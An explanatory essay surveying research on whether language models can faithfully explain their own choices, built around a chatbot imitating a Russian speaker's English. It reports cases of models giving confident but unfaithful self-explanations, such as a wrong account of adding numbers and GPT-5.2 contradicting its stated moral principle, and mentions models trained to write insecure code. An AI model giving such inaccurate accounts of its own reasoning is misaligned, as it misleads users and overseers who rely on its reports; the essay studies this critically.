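Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the researchers' tools and not from the model. Understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human work. The model could also have done something like carrying the 1 in the part that the researchers couldn't see. But the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer, so I think the model's explanation was very probably wrong.

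### Could a missing article work the same way?

A model also learns to write like a Russian speaker and to explain Russian speakers' English from partly different texts. The writing may owe less to grammar guides than to stories with Russian characters, forum posts by real learners, or learner English in general. When the model writes "I went to library", the cause might be any of these:

- the request for a Russian speaker, which activates something the model has learned about Russian grammar;
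- the same request, which activates a stock "Russian character" who drops articles in fiction;
- the word "intermediate" or "learner", which makes missing articles more likely whatever the first language;
- a sentence with a missing article elsewhere in the conversation.

The model could explain all four cases by saying "because Russian has no articles". That would be accurate in the first case and a plausible substitute for the real cause in the other three. As with the sum, the model would be giving a textbook explanation for a process that may or may not follow the textbook.

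The difference is that the model's account of the sum was specific enough to be wrong in detail. "Because Russian has no articles" is vague, and several processes could make it partly true. The swap of "Russian" for "Spanish" from the first section shows only whether the name of the language matters. Replacing "Russian" with "Polish", another language without articles, would help to separate the grammar from the stock character. If a Polish speaker in the model's prose drops as many articles as a Russian one, and a Spanish speaker drops far fewer, the model's explanation becomes more believable. (It isn't proof, since fiction may also have a stock Polish character.)

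There is some reason to think the explanation could be true. Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same internal signals for an idea, such as smallness, in English, French and Chinese. This suggests that a model can apply what it learns in one language to another, so what it learned from Russian text could perhaps affect the English it writes. But the experiment tested the meanings of words, so it doesn't show that Russian grammar affects a model's English when a user asks it to write like a Russian speaker.

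Finding Russian grammar inside the model wouldn't be enough to show the cause either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. Because the prompt mentions Russian, the model might represent the fact that Russian lacks articles but not use it when choosing the next word. To show that this fact causes the model to drop articles, researchers have to change its internal representation and see whether the model starts writing "the" again.

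Anthropic found the cause of a different word choice. Claude had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it started the line, it had an internal signal for "rabbit", the word the line would end on. When researchers suppressed that signal, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. When they put in a signal for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. "I picked the rhyme first and wrote the line towards it" would therefore have been a true explanation. So a model's word choice can have a cause that the model could give in an explanation, and researchers can sometimes find it. The article is a harder case than the rhyme, because an imitation contains dozens of small choices and each may have several causes.

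### Reports that change with a label

Szeider tested whether a model's reports about itself stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. The reports were about how the model was coping with a task, but the method could also apply to reports about why it made a choice.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. The models weren't told that the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their "current processing state" in words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings purely as output and doesn't claim that the models feel anything.

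In the main version, the models could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control version, the extra tool checked the system's status and reported that everything was running normally. The task was the same throughout, and none of the 200 runs succeeded.

After the models used the relief tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. To see which words mattered, Szeider also combined the soothing description with a plainer reply, and a plainer description with the soothing reply. In another version, the models had the full relief tool but were told to ignore its language and report only on whether their submissions were succeeding. The table shows the average change in rating from when the models used the tool to their next action.

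| Model | Full relief tool | Soothing description only | Soothing reply only | Status tool | Told to ignore the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 | never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

The description alone lowered Claude's ratings about as much as the full tool did. The ratings were still about 1.3 points lower five actions later.

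The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates the comparison. If they used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Ratings fell less after the status tool, which is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. But a model under "strain" has more reason to reset itself than to check a system's status, so the models may not have used the two tools at comparable moments. For GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with, the difference between the tools wasn't statistically significant. The plainer description still included the promise of "a fresh start", so it wasn't entirely neutral.

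The most informative result comes from instructing models to ignore the tool's language. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably think "processing state" meant something other than progress on the task. With it, the only correct report was that the submissions were still failing, but the ratings from Gemini and Grok still dropped significantly. One unusual run inflates Gemini's −2.41, and the plain average is −1.71. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely in this version for a reliable result. Szeider didn't test the status tool with the same instruction, so part of the remaining drop could result from any break from failed submissions.

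Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what suited a story about relief, without any internal change. Or the description may have changed something inside them, which they then reported accurately, as a patient may truly feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. The experiment can't show which is right, but in both cases the ratings don't reliably show how the task is going.

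The sugar-pill interpretation doesn't support a model's explanation of a finished text, because nothing a user says afterwards can change what caused "I went to library". If a model attributes the sentence to Russian grammar when the user asks about "this Slavic-style passage", and to the learner's level when the user asks about "this intermediate passage", the label has changed the explanation without changing the cause. Both explanations could be true, since a sentence can have more than one cause, but if the model gives each as the main reason, at least one of them must be wrong.

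### Are the tests fair to self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Most of these tests change or delete part of the input and check how the output changes. They rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020 for an earlier generation of systems, and Herrewijnen's group thinks three of those assumptions fail for language models.

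One assumption is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs on the same prompt. That is a good objection to any test that relies on a single run, but a much weaker one to a comparison of two rates over 200 runs each, where most of the random variation averages out.

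The tests also assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. But removing a comma can change a model's output, so if a researcher replaces "Russian" with "Spanish" and the text changes, the new language may not be the reason. The researcher can check by also measuring the effect of edits that shouldn't matter. If removing a comma changes the rate of dropped articles by two percentage points and switching to "Spanish" changes it by 20, sensitivity to small edits can't explain the larger change.

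The assumption that causes the most trouble is that each part of the input contributes independently. In the teacher's case, the request might name Russian and also include a sample by a Russian student, and either could be enough to make the model drop articles. If so, a researcher who removes only one of them will see no change and wrongly conclude that it had no influence. The researcher also has to try removing both.

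A model may also rely on what it learned in training and largely ignore the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention models that still classify text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. They concede that this can be evidence against an explanation that credited those words. Deleting words can also make a prompt so odd that a model refuses to answer, but replacing the name of one language with another keeps the request natural.

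These objections are mostly reasons to design better tests, not to abandon testing. They also apply to the evidence that self-explanations are unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful" partly because of earlier studies, including the one by Turpin and colleagues, that changed the input to look for an effect. If such tests are unreliable, their negative results are less convincing too.

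They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the tests: a model is unlikely to be examining its own reasoning when it explains an answer, because it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. This is plausible and fits the example of the sum, but it is a claim about how models work that needs its own evidence. Other researchers have begun to collect some, for instance by comparing models' reports with the probabilities those models assign to words.

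Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, as well as by whether they are faithful. They keep faithfulness because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they haven't tested the proposal.

I think the danger of a false explanation depends on what the user wants to do. A teacher who needs a worksheet on articles can use the model's explanation after checking the passage and the facts about Russian, even if it doesn't give the real cause. A user who wants to change the style needs the real cause. For example, the model might attribute its short sentences to the word "intermediate" in the request when it was actually copying a sample from earlier in the chat. Asking for an "advanced" speaker may then not make the sentences longer.

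## Can models observe their own choices, and can training improve it?

In the most careful test on language, models without special training showed little sign of observing their own word choices. Some large models can occasionally detect a change that researchers make inside them. Training can teach a model to predict what would have changed its answer, but so far only on narrow tasks, and another model trained on the same facts sometimes predicts this just as well. None of these experiments asked a model why it wrote in a certain style, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can explain, for example, why it left out the article in "I went to library".

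### Do a model's answers match its own probabilities?

A model's probabilities show which of two sentences it is more likely to write, so researchers can compare them with the model's answer to a direct question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, did this with three Flan-T5 models and three early GPT models. For example, they compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", then asked which was the better English sentence. The answers often differed from the probabilities, and the probabilities usually gave results at least as good. The match generally got worse as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

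Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule. Likewise, a chatbot that gives a poor account of when AAE speakers omit "to be" may still omit it in the right places.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, went further and tested whether models have privileged access to their own probabilities. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. (Anyone can download an open model and read its probabilities, which most commercial chatbots don't reveal.) They measured each model's preference in two ways:

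direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

They tried eight wordings of the question. When a question included both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour whichever sentence comes first.

Every model picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance with both methods, but the two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. For example, if each method were right on 90% of the pairs, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 86.5% of them, compared with 82% if their errors were unrelated. Only about a third of the pairs that the model got wrong by one method would also be wrong by the other. A model's judgments about sentences and its writing habits therefore seem to draw on partly different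 knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Even a weak match could reflect some self-knowledge. Song and colleagues looked for it by comparing each model with very similar models.

If two models, A and B, learned from the same text but started from different random numbers, their probabilities might favour the same sentence in 90 of 100 pairs and different sentences in the other ten. If A has access to its own probabilities, its answers about those ten pairs should agree with them more often than with B's. If its answers agree with each model's probabilities five times, they reveal as much about B as about A, and must come from something both models learned, such as the rules for verbs in grammar books.

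A comparison with a very different model can be misleading. Suppose C is much weaker than A, and their probabilities differ on 40 pairs. A's answers might match its own probabilities on 28 of those pairs and C's on only 12. A could get this result without self-knowledge, simply because it is better at English than C, both when it answers questions and when it assigns probabilities.

Song and colleagues measured how well each model's answers predicted its own probabilities and those of every other model in the set, using the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for the comparison to be informative. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. A model's answers didn't predict its own probabilities significantly better than those of a near twin or another model in its family. The correlation was about 0.03 higher for a model's own probabilities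 than for those of unrelated models, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how similar the models' probabilities were.

The result was the same for a simpler task, choosing which of two words should come next. Some test sentences were nonsense or random strings of words, so the two methods couldn't agree just because both gave the right answer. Agreement on these sentences would have been good evidence that the model had access to its own preferences, but Song and colleagues found no advantage there either.

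This is a null result, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. The strictest comparison was also narrow, because only one family, OLMo, included near twins, and those models hadn't been through the training that turns a model into an assistant. I think the wording of the questions matters too. A model could answer "Which sentence is better English?" correctly from its knowledge of English, without trying to report what it would write itself.

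The result is a reason to be cautious about a model's general claims about its style, such as "I tend to drop articles when I write as a Russian speaker". But Song and colleagues didn't ask about the causes of a choice, and their sentence pairs tested ordinary English grammar, not learner English or dialect.

### Understanding a form and producing it

Direct questions can still reveal something that probabilities don't. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested stress, which can change the meaning of a sentence. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" means that she gave the teacher nothing else, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" means that nobody else got one. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stressed word with capitals, bold type, italics or underlining.

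All 17 models did better than chance in the comparison of probabilities. Small models did worse when asked to choose between the sentences, but some larger ones did much better. The best, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, chose correctly 95.3% of the time.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in capitals or bold type without being asked. Both sentences in a pair are therefore unlikely, which makes their probabilities a poor guide to whether the model understands the difference. When the model is asked to choose between them directly, it only has to read the sentences, not produce them. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally less for direct choices.

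He compares direct questions to tests of comprehension, and probabilities to tests of production. On this view, a model's answers may show a different part of its knowledge of language than its probabilities do, so the low agreement that Song and colleagues found doesn't make the answers worthless.

This fits De Timmerman and colleagues' finding that models recognised AAE well but seldom wrote it. Pasternak suggests testing his explanation further on non-standard dialects. If it holds there, a chatbot's opinion on whether "she fun" is good AAE could be reliable even if the chatbot almost never writes AAE. But the chatbot would form that opinion by reading the sentence, and Pasternak doesn't claim that such opinions reveal how a model came to write a sentence.

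### Models that predict or describe their own behaviour

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from asking models to predict their own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "Would your answer to this prompt be an even or an odd number?" and "What would be the second character of your answer?" The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared the answer with the prediction.

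At first, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same kind of facts about the target model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model.

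Song and colleagues object that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, like A and C in the example above. Llama may predict itself better because its training gave it similar habits for predicting and answering, without any inner observation. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They changed a trained model's behaviour with further training that included no facts about the new behaviour, and the model's predictions shifted towards it.

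*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such gains. It reports that models described their own tendencies better after training on one test, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of what they did. The training had made their behaviour more typical, so part of the apparent gain did not require self-knowledge. A model trained to explain its learner English could improve for the same reason if the training also made its errors more typical.

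Binder and colleagues' method has an advantage for questions about style because the model predicts its choice before writing anything, so it can't read the answer off its own text. A researcher could ask, "If you continued 'I went to' as a Russian speaker, would you write 'the' next?" This is close to the short questions that the models in the study learned to answer. Predicting the style of a whole paragraph is much harder. The models struggled to predict properties that depend on long outputs, such as a story, and GPT-4o had difficulty predicting even the third word of a reply. A correct prediction also doesn't explain why the model makes that choice.

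Betley and colleagues took a different approach in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to Song and colleagues, models trained to behave in a particular way, such as writing insecure computer code, could then describe the habit ("The code I write is insecure"). Such a habit is closer to style because it runs through many outputs. But Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already connect insecure code with people who admit to writing it. Learner English would have the same problem, because many people who drop articles also write about dropping them.

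One experiment on self-reports involved style, although that wasn't its purpose. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature setting was high or low, which it seemed to do correctly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later study in which the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I went to library" and then says it was imitating a Russian speaker may be inferring this from the sentence.

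### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

A more direct method is to change something inside the model and see whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses a version he calls concept injection. The basic technique is the same as the steering that made models write more AAE, but Lindsey asks the model whether it notices anything.

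In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's internal activations while it read text in capitals, and subtracted those for a control text. He added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything in capitals or about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words.

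Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most suitable layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the standard versions of the models made no false reports in 100 control trials, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. But they depended on a question that raised the possibility of injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar experiment, which tells the model to expect an injected thought in half of the trials. A user who asks why the model left out an article gives no such warning.

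Capital letters are a feature of style, so this example is closer to the teacher's question than most. But it tests whether a model can detect a strong, artificial signal, whereas imitating a learner involves many weak ones. Lindsey also warns that the model may have invented the rest of its description, such as its remark that the thought was "overly intense".

In another experiment, he asked Opus 4.1 a question that a user might ask, whether it had meant to write a particular word. He made it look as though the model had answered with "bread" where the word made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When he injected the idea of bread into the model's calculations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have used a trace of its earlier state to decide whether it had meant to write "bread".

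This is good evidence that internal states can affect a self-report. But the report was false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the idea. Similarly, if a request to write like a Russian speaker has activated the idea of missing articles, the model may say that it left out "the" on purpose, even where it did so because it was copying a sentence that lacked it.

Ferrara looked for this kind of ability in eight open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and found none. He altered the models' internal calculations in some runs but not others, then asked whether anything had changed. His main measure was the chance that a model scored an altered run higher than an unaltered one. The models averaged 0.5007, and guessing would give 0.5.

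However, the untrained models evidently contained information about the changes that they didn't use in their answers. In the two models examined most closely, a simple program that read their internal numbers could detect the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A specially trained model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

Ferrara's results don't contradict Lindsey's, because he tested different and probably much smaller models and made different kinds of changes. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a chatbot may fail to report why it left out an article even when the cause has left a clear trace inside it.

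### Training a model to predict what would change its answer

If the problem lies between the internal signal and the answer, training might fix it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question: what a given internal signal responds to, how replacing part of the model's internal calculations would affect its output, and how removing part of the prompt would affect it.

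The question about the prompt is the most relevant to style. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed the answer, then trained Qwen to predict whether it would. They also trained Llama 3.1, a model of the same size, on the same facts about Qwen. The table shows how often each model's predictions about Qwen were completely correct.

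| Model making the prediction | Replacing internal calculations | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint mattered in about half. The bottom row may be the most useful result for an ordinary user because it shows that a model can rely on a hint while nearly always predicting that the hint makes no difference.

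Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access, but the two models aren't closely related, so the objection by Song and colleagues applies here too. The experiment on internal signals did include closely related models, and the advantage disappeared when they were compared. Llama 3.1's descriptions of its own signals scored 76.2 out of 100, while descriptions of those signals by its predecessor, Llama 3, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues also find that a model explains another better when the two have similar internal signals, so similarity may account for much of what they call privileged access.

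*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same two model families and prompts from real conversations. Training again made models much better at predicting how their answers would change, but a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that model's changes just as well as the model itself did. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also concludes that the evidence on privileged access is mixed.

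This matters for the claim that a chatbot is the best source of information about its own choices, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a correct explanation. A second model that has learned how the first one responds to "Russian" and "Spanish" could explain the missing articles without access to the first model's internal states.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it's supposed to explain. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens to the explanations then. They first recorded how Qwen3-8B responded with and without a cue, such as a hint, and wrote correct explanations of those responses. They then trained the model to give these explanations while holding its behaviour close to the original:

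loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

Training minimizes the loss, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes drift. Some drift remained, and drift can make the explanations used in training false. For example, the original model might have answered A with the hint and B without it, so the explanation used in training was "The answer would change to B". If the trained model answers B in both cases, that explanation is no longer true.

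In most of these cases, the trained model gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour, although it had never seen such an explanation. It did so 79% of the time with hints and 82% of the time in a task where it judged people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person. The effect disappeared when λ was zero and the model's behaviour drifted further.

Guo and colleagues also found a sign of the connection inside the trained model. When they replaced parts of its internal calculations, the effects on its answers and on its explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the limit on drift. This suggests that the first model had come to use many of the same calculations for answering and explaining.

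The conditions for the effect aren't yet clear. When the training explanations contained random mistakes, about 70% of the explanations had to fit the model's current behaviour for the training to work. But explanations taken from Llama also worked, although only 53% of them agreed with those for the original Qwen. Perhaps another model's consistent habits do less harm than random mistakes. An experiment that varied the speed of training also gave evidence against the researchers' idea that agreement is the main condition.

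The third task is the most like a style request. The prompt described the user's role, such as kindergarten teacher, and the model wrote a free response that either helped or refused. The model then had to say whether it would have responded differently without the role. In cases where the old and new explanations differed, the new one matched the model's new behaviour 63% of the time, the lowest rate of the three tasks.

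One could replace the role with "a Russian speaker" and the refusal with missing articles. The model would then be trained to answer nearly the same question the teacher has, which is whether the articles would still be missing if the request hadn't mentioned Russian. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would be harder than the refusal task because the answer is a change in how often articles are missing across many passages, and several cues may affect that rate. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so a model that can explain its refusals may not be able to explain its missing articles.

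### A true report and a report that arises because it is true

A model's explanation of its style may be true but come from general knowledge of grammar rather than from observing its own choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They count a report as introspection only if it is both.

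To study the difference, they needed preferences that a model couldn't guess. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. Each product had five attributes, and its value to the character was a weighted sum:

value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

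Here each x is an attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight p is how much the character cares about that attribute. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to choose between pairs of products as the character would. They never showed it the weights or trained it to describe them. They then worked out from its choices which weights it was using, and asked it in a separate conversation to state them.

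After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. After 3,000 steps, its choices had improved slightly, to 0.92, and the correlation between its stated and actual weights had risen to 0.83. Practice at making the decisions had also taught the model to describe them, though this took much longer than learning to make them well.

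Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices but described their preferences worse than chance, and the researchers can't explain why. A model with 14 billion parameters gave better reports when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers. They suspect the preferences have to be stored early in the network so that the parts that put information into words can use them.

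Before training, most of the models described their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues think common sense guided both the choices and the reports, since anyone can guess that people prefer a quiet washing machine. The random preferences could not be guessed this way. But it is common knowledge that Russian has no articles, so a model's accurate report about its Russian-influenced English is weak evidence of introspection.

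They still left open whether the reports came from observing the decisions themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on such choices could also store a separate fact in the model, such as "Gregor dislikes noise", which the model could then repeat correctly without observing how it decides.

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for a shared cause of their choices and self-reports. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one good and one poor self-reporter that chose equally well. They measured how much each newly trained part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the poor ones, where 1 means the patterns are identical. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer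 parts than the poor ones to recover the same effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's accurate reports can share a cause with its behaviour. But the scores of good and poor reporters overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model is introspecting. A good reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", a model whose accurate reports don't share a cause with its behaviour.

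The preferences were also stable habits, so the result supports at most a general statement such as "I usually leave out 'the' after a preposition". It doesn't show that a model can identify why it left out one particular "the". Even for the general statement, a fair test would need an invented learner with arbitrary habits, such as one who drops "the" before long words but keeps it before short ones.

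## How can one explanation of a style be checked?

A user can check some claims in an explanation by counting, but others require running the model dozens of times. The example below goes through the whole process. The email, the explanation and the results of the repeated runs are invented, and no model produced them. Only the figures credited to named studies are real.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email of about 80 words to a colleague called Anna, written as an intermediate Russian speaker would write it. The request lists what to cover: a hotel room for a meeting, the price, the contract and the number of guests. The chatbot writes:

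> Dear Anna,
>
> Yesterday I spoke with manager of hotel about our meeting in May. He can give us a room with big table, but price depends from the number of guests. Please pay attention on the last page of contract, because there is mistake in my name. If I will have time tomorrow, I will send you a new version. Could you tell me by Friday how many people are coming and what they want to eat?
>
> Best wishes,
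> Oleg

The user then asks which features the chatbot used and why. It makes five claims:

- "I dropped the articles throughout."
- "I avoided relative clauses."
- "'Depends from' and 'pay attention on' use the same prepositions as Russian."
- "'If I will have time' is a typical Russian error because Russian has no future tense."
- "I left out articles because you asked for a Russian speaker, and Russian has no articles."

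Two of these claims are about the text, two are about Russian, and the last is about what caused the model to write this way.

### Count what is there

English requires an article in ten places in this email. The writer included four ("a room", "the number", "the last page" and "a new version") and left out six (before "manager", "hotel", "big table", "price", "contract" and "mistake"). The explanation "I dropped the articles throughout" is therefore false, but "I dropped most of the articles" would be true.

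The count also suggests that the imitation is too strong. Four of the ten places need "a", and six need "the" with a singular noun. At the average rates that Derkach and Alexopoulou's statistical model predicted for Russian speakers, a learner would leave out about two of the ten articles (4 × 0.27 + 6 × 0.18 = 2.2). Some learners leave out far more than the average, so leaving out six isn't impossible.

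Real learners also make other kinds of mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual students, lists one English learner's errors as 37 spelling errors, 30 wrong word choices, 28 extra words, 23 missing words and only 17 article errors. One learner is weak evidence, but an email with six missing articles and perfect spelling looks more like a textbook description of a Russian speaker's English than like this student's writing.

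### Compare what is missing

The email contains no relative clauses, such as "that he offered" in "the room that he offered". Many short emails have none, so their absence doesn't show that the model avoided them. To check this, the user needs to know how often the model would have used one without the style instruction.

To find out, the user can delete "as an intermediate Russian speaker would" from the request and run the rest 20 times, each in a new chat. If only four of the 20 plain emails contain a relative clause, an email without one is not unusual, and the claim has no support. If all 20 contain one, the claim is much more believable. If the instruction made no difference, the styled email would be the only one of the 21 without a relative clause just once in 21 times.

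The result could easily fall in between. If 14 of the 20 plain emails contain a relative clause, the model leaves them out 30% of the time even without the style instruction, so a single styled email can't show whether the instruction had an effect. The user would have to run the styled request 20 times as well. A drop from 14 to 3 would be good evidence that the instruction reduces relative clauses.

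Even then, the model may not have "avoided" relative clauses. It may have written shorter sentences because the request said "intermediate", and shorter sentences have less room for relative clauses. Russian isn't an obvious reason to avoid them either, since it has relative clauses too, often with *kotory* ("which").

### Look up the claims about Russian

A dictionary confirms the claim about prepositions. Russian uses *zavisit ot*, literally "depends from", and *obratit vnimanie na*, literally "turn attention on". But Italian uses "from" with its verb for "depend" too, so "depends from" could also come from an Italian writer.

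The model correctly identified an error common among Russian speakers but explained it with a false claim about the future tense. Russian has a future tense and uses it after "if" when talking about the future, which is why Russian speakers may write "if I will have time". *RILEC* classes "will" in conditionals as an error that comes from a tense Russian does have, and excludes errors with English tenses that Russian lacks. It also notes that Spanish speakers often make this mistake.

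A teacher who doesn't know Russian could easily miss this. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people's ability to judge an explanation depends on their expertise, and that technical terms can make a flawed explanation convincing to a non-expert.

Checking what Russian speakers write in English requires a learner corpus, because a grammar or dictionary shows only what Russian allows. *RILEC* prints part of a student's essay that contains "pay attention on their nutrition" and "if we will have enough time". The student correctly writes "pay more attention to our health" in the sentence before "pay attention on". Learners are often inconsistent like this, so an explanation that says a mistake was made "throughout" may be describing an unrealistic imitation.

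What can be checked also depends on the corpus. The student's essay comes from REALEC, a publicly available collection of 18,710 essays by Russian speakers. A researcher can use REALEC to show that Russian speakers write "depends from", but not that they do so more often than other learners. That comparison requires a collection such as ICLE, which has essays by speakers of 26 languages, including Russian. EFCAMDAT has about 1.18 million essays, but *StudentSim* reports that access requires an academic affiliation and a signed agreement.

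The particular wrong preposition in the email is more informative than the number of wrong prepositions. Counting broad types of error won't help much, because errors with articles and similar words, prepositions and verbs are among the most frequent in general collections of learner English, according to *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026). The email has all three, but many people who speak no Russian would make them too.

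A researcher could also test whether the email as a whole looks Russian, using the probability method from Uluslu and colleagues. They relate it to a calculation used in forensic work, which compares how well two hypotheses about a writer explain the same text:

log-likelihood ratio = log [P(email | Russian speaker) / P(email | Japanese speaker)]

A positive result favours Russian, and a breakdown by word would show whether the missing articles or "depends from" contributed more. The method needs a model whose probabilities can be inspected, but all the model runs in the study cost less than $19 in computing time. An 80-word email is weak evidence, though, because the method is generally more accurate on longer texts. Russian wasn't among the languages in the study, so the method would first need to be tested on texts by real Russian-speaking learners of English.

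### Change the language in the request

None of the checks so far shows why the model left out the articles. To find out, the user has to change the suspected cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a moral dilemma about a car. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, killing four men, instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. That sounded reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved, which contradicted its explanation.

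For the email, the user can replace "Russian" with "Japanese" in one version of the prompt and with "non-native" in another, keeping "intermediate" and everything else the same. Japanese is useful here because it also has no articles, as Matta and colleagues note. Suppose the user generates 50 emails with each version and calculates the share of required articles that are missing. The table shows four possible results.

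| "Russian" | "Japanese" | "Non-native" | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The model drops articles for any learner |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | The named language matters, perhaps because it has no articles |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | Something about "Russian" matters, but probably not its lack of articles |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The original email was unusual |

If all three rates are 60%, the word "Russian" may still have had an effect, because it implies that the writer isn't a native speaker. But Russian grammar probably wasn't the reason. If only "non-native" gives a lower rate, the user could also try Spanish. A high rate for Spanish would suggest that naming any foreign language makes the model drop articles.

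If only "Russian" gives a high rate, the model may be copying a stock Russian character from fiction. If all three rates are 20%, the six missing articles were largely due to chance, and the model explained one unusual email as if it reflected a consistent choice.

The prepositions may reveal more than the articles. If "depends from" appears in 30 of the 50 Russian emails and none of the Japanese ones, naming Russian has added something more specific than general learner English. That could be knowledge of Russian grammar or a memorised list of mistakes that Russians make, and the swap can't distinguish between them.

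The swap works only if nothing else in the request points to Russian. If the user had asked for an email from "Oleg", the name would still suggest Russian after the swap. The detailed prompts used by Gao and colleagues would be harder to adapt, because they named the first language and also listed its traits, so a researcher would have to replace the whole list.

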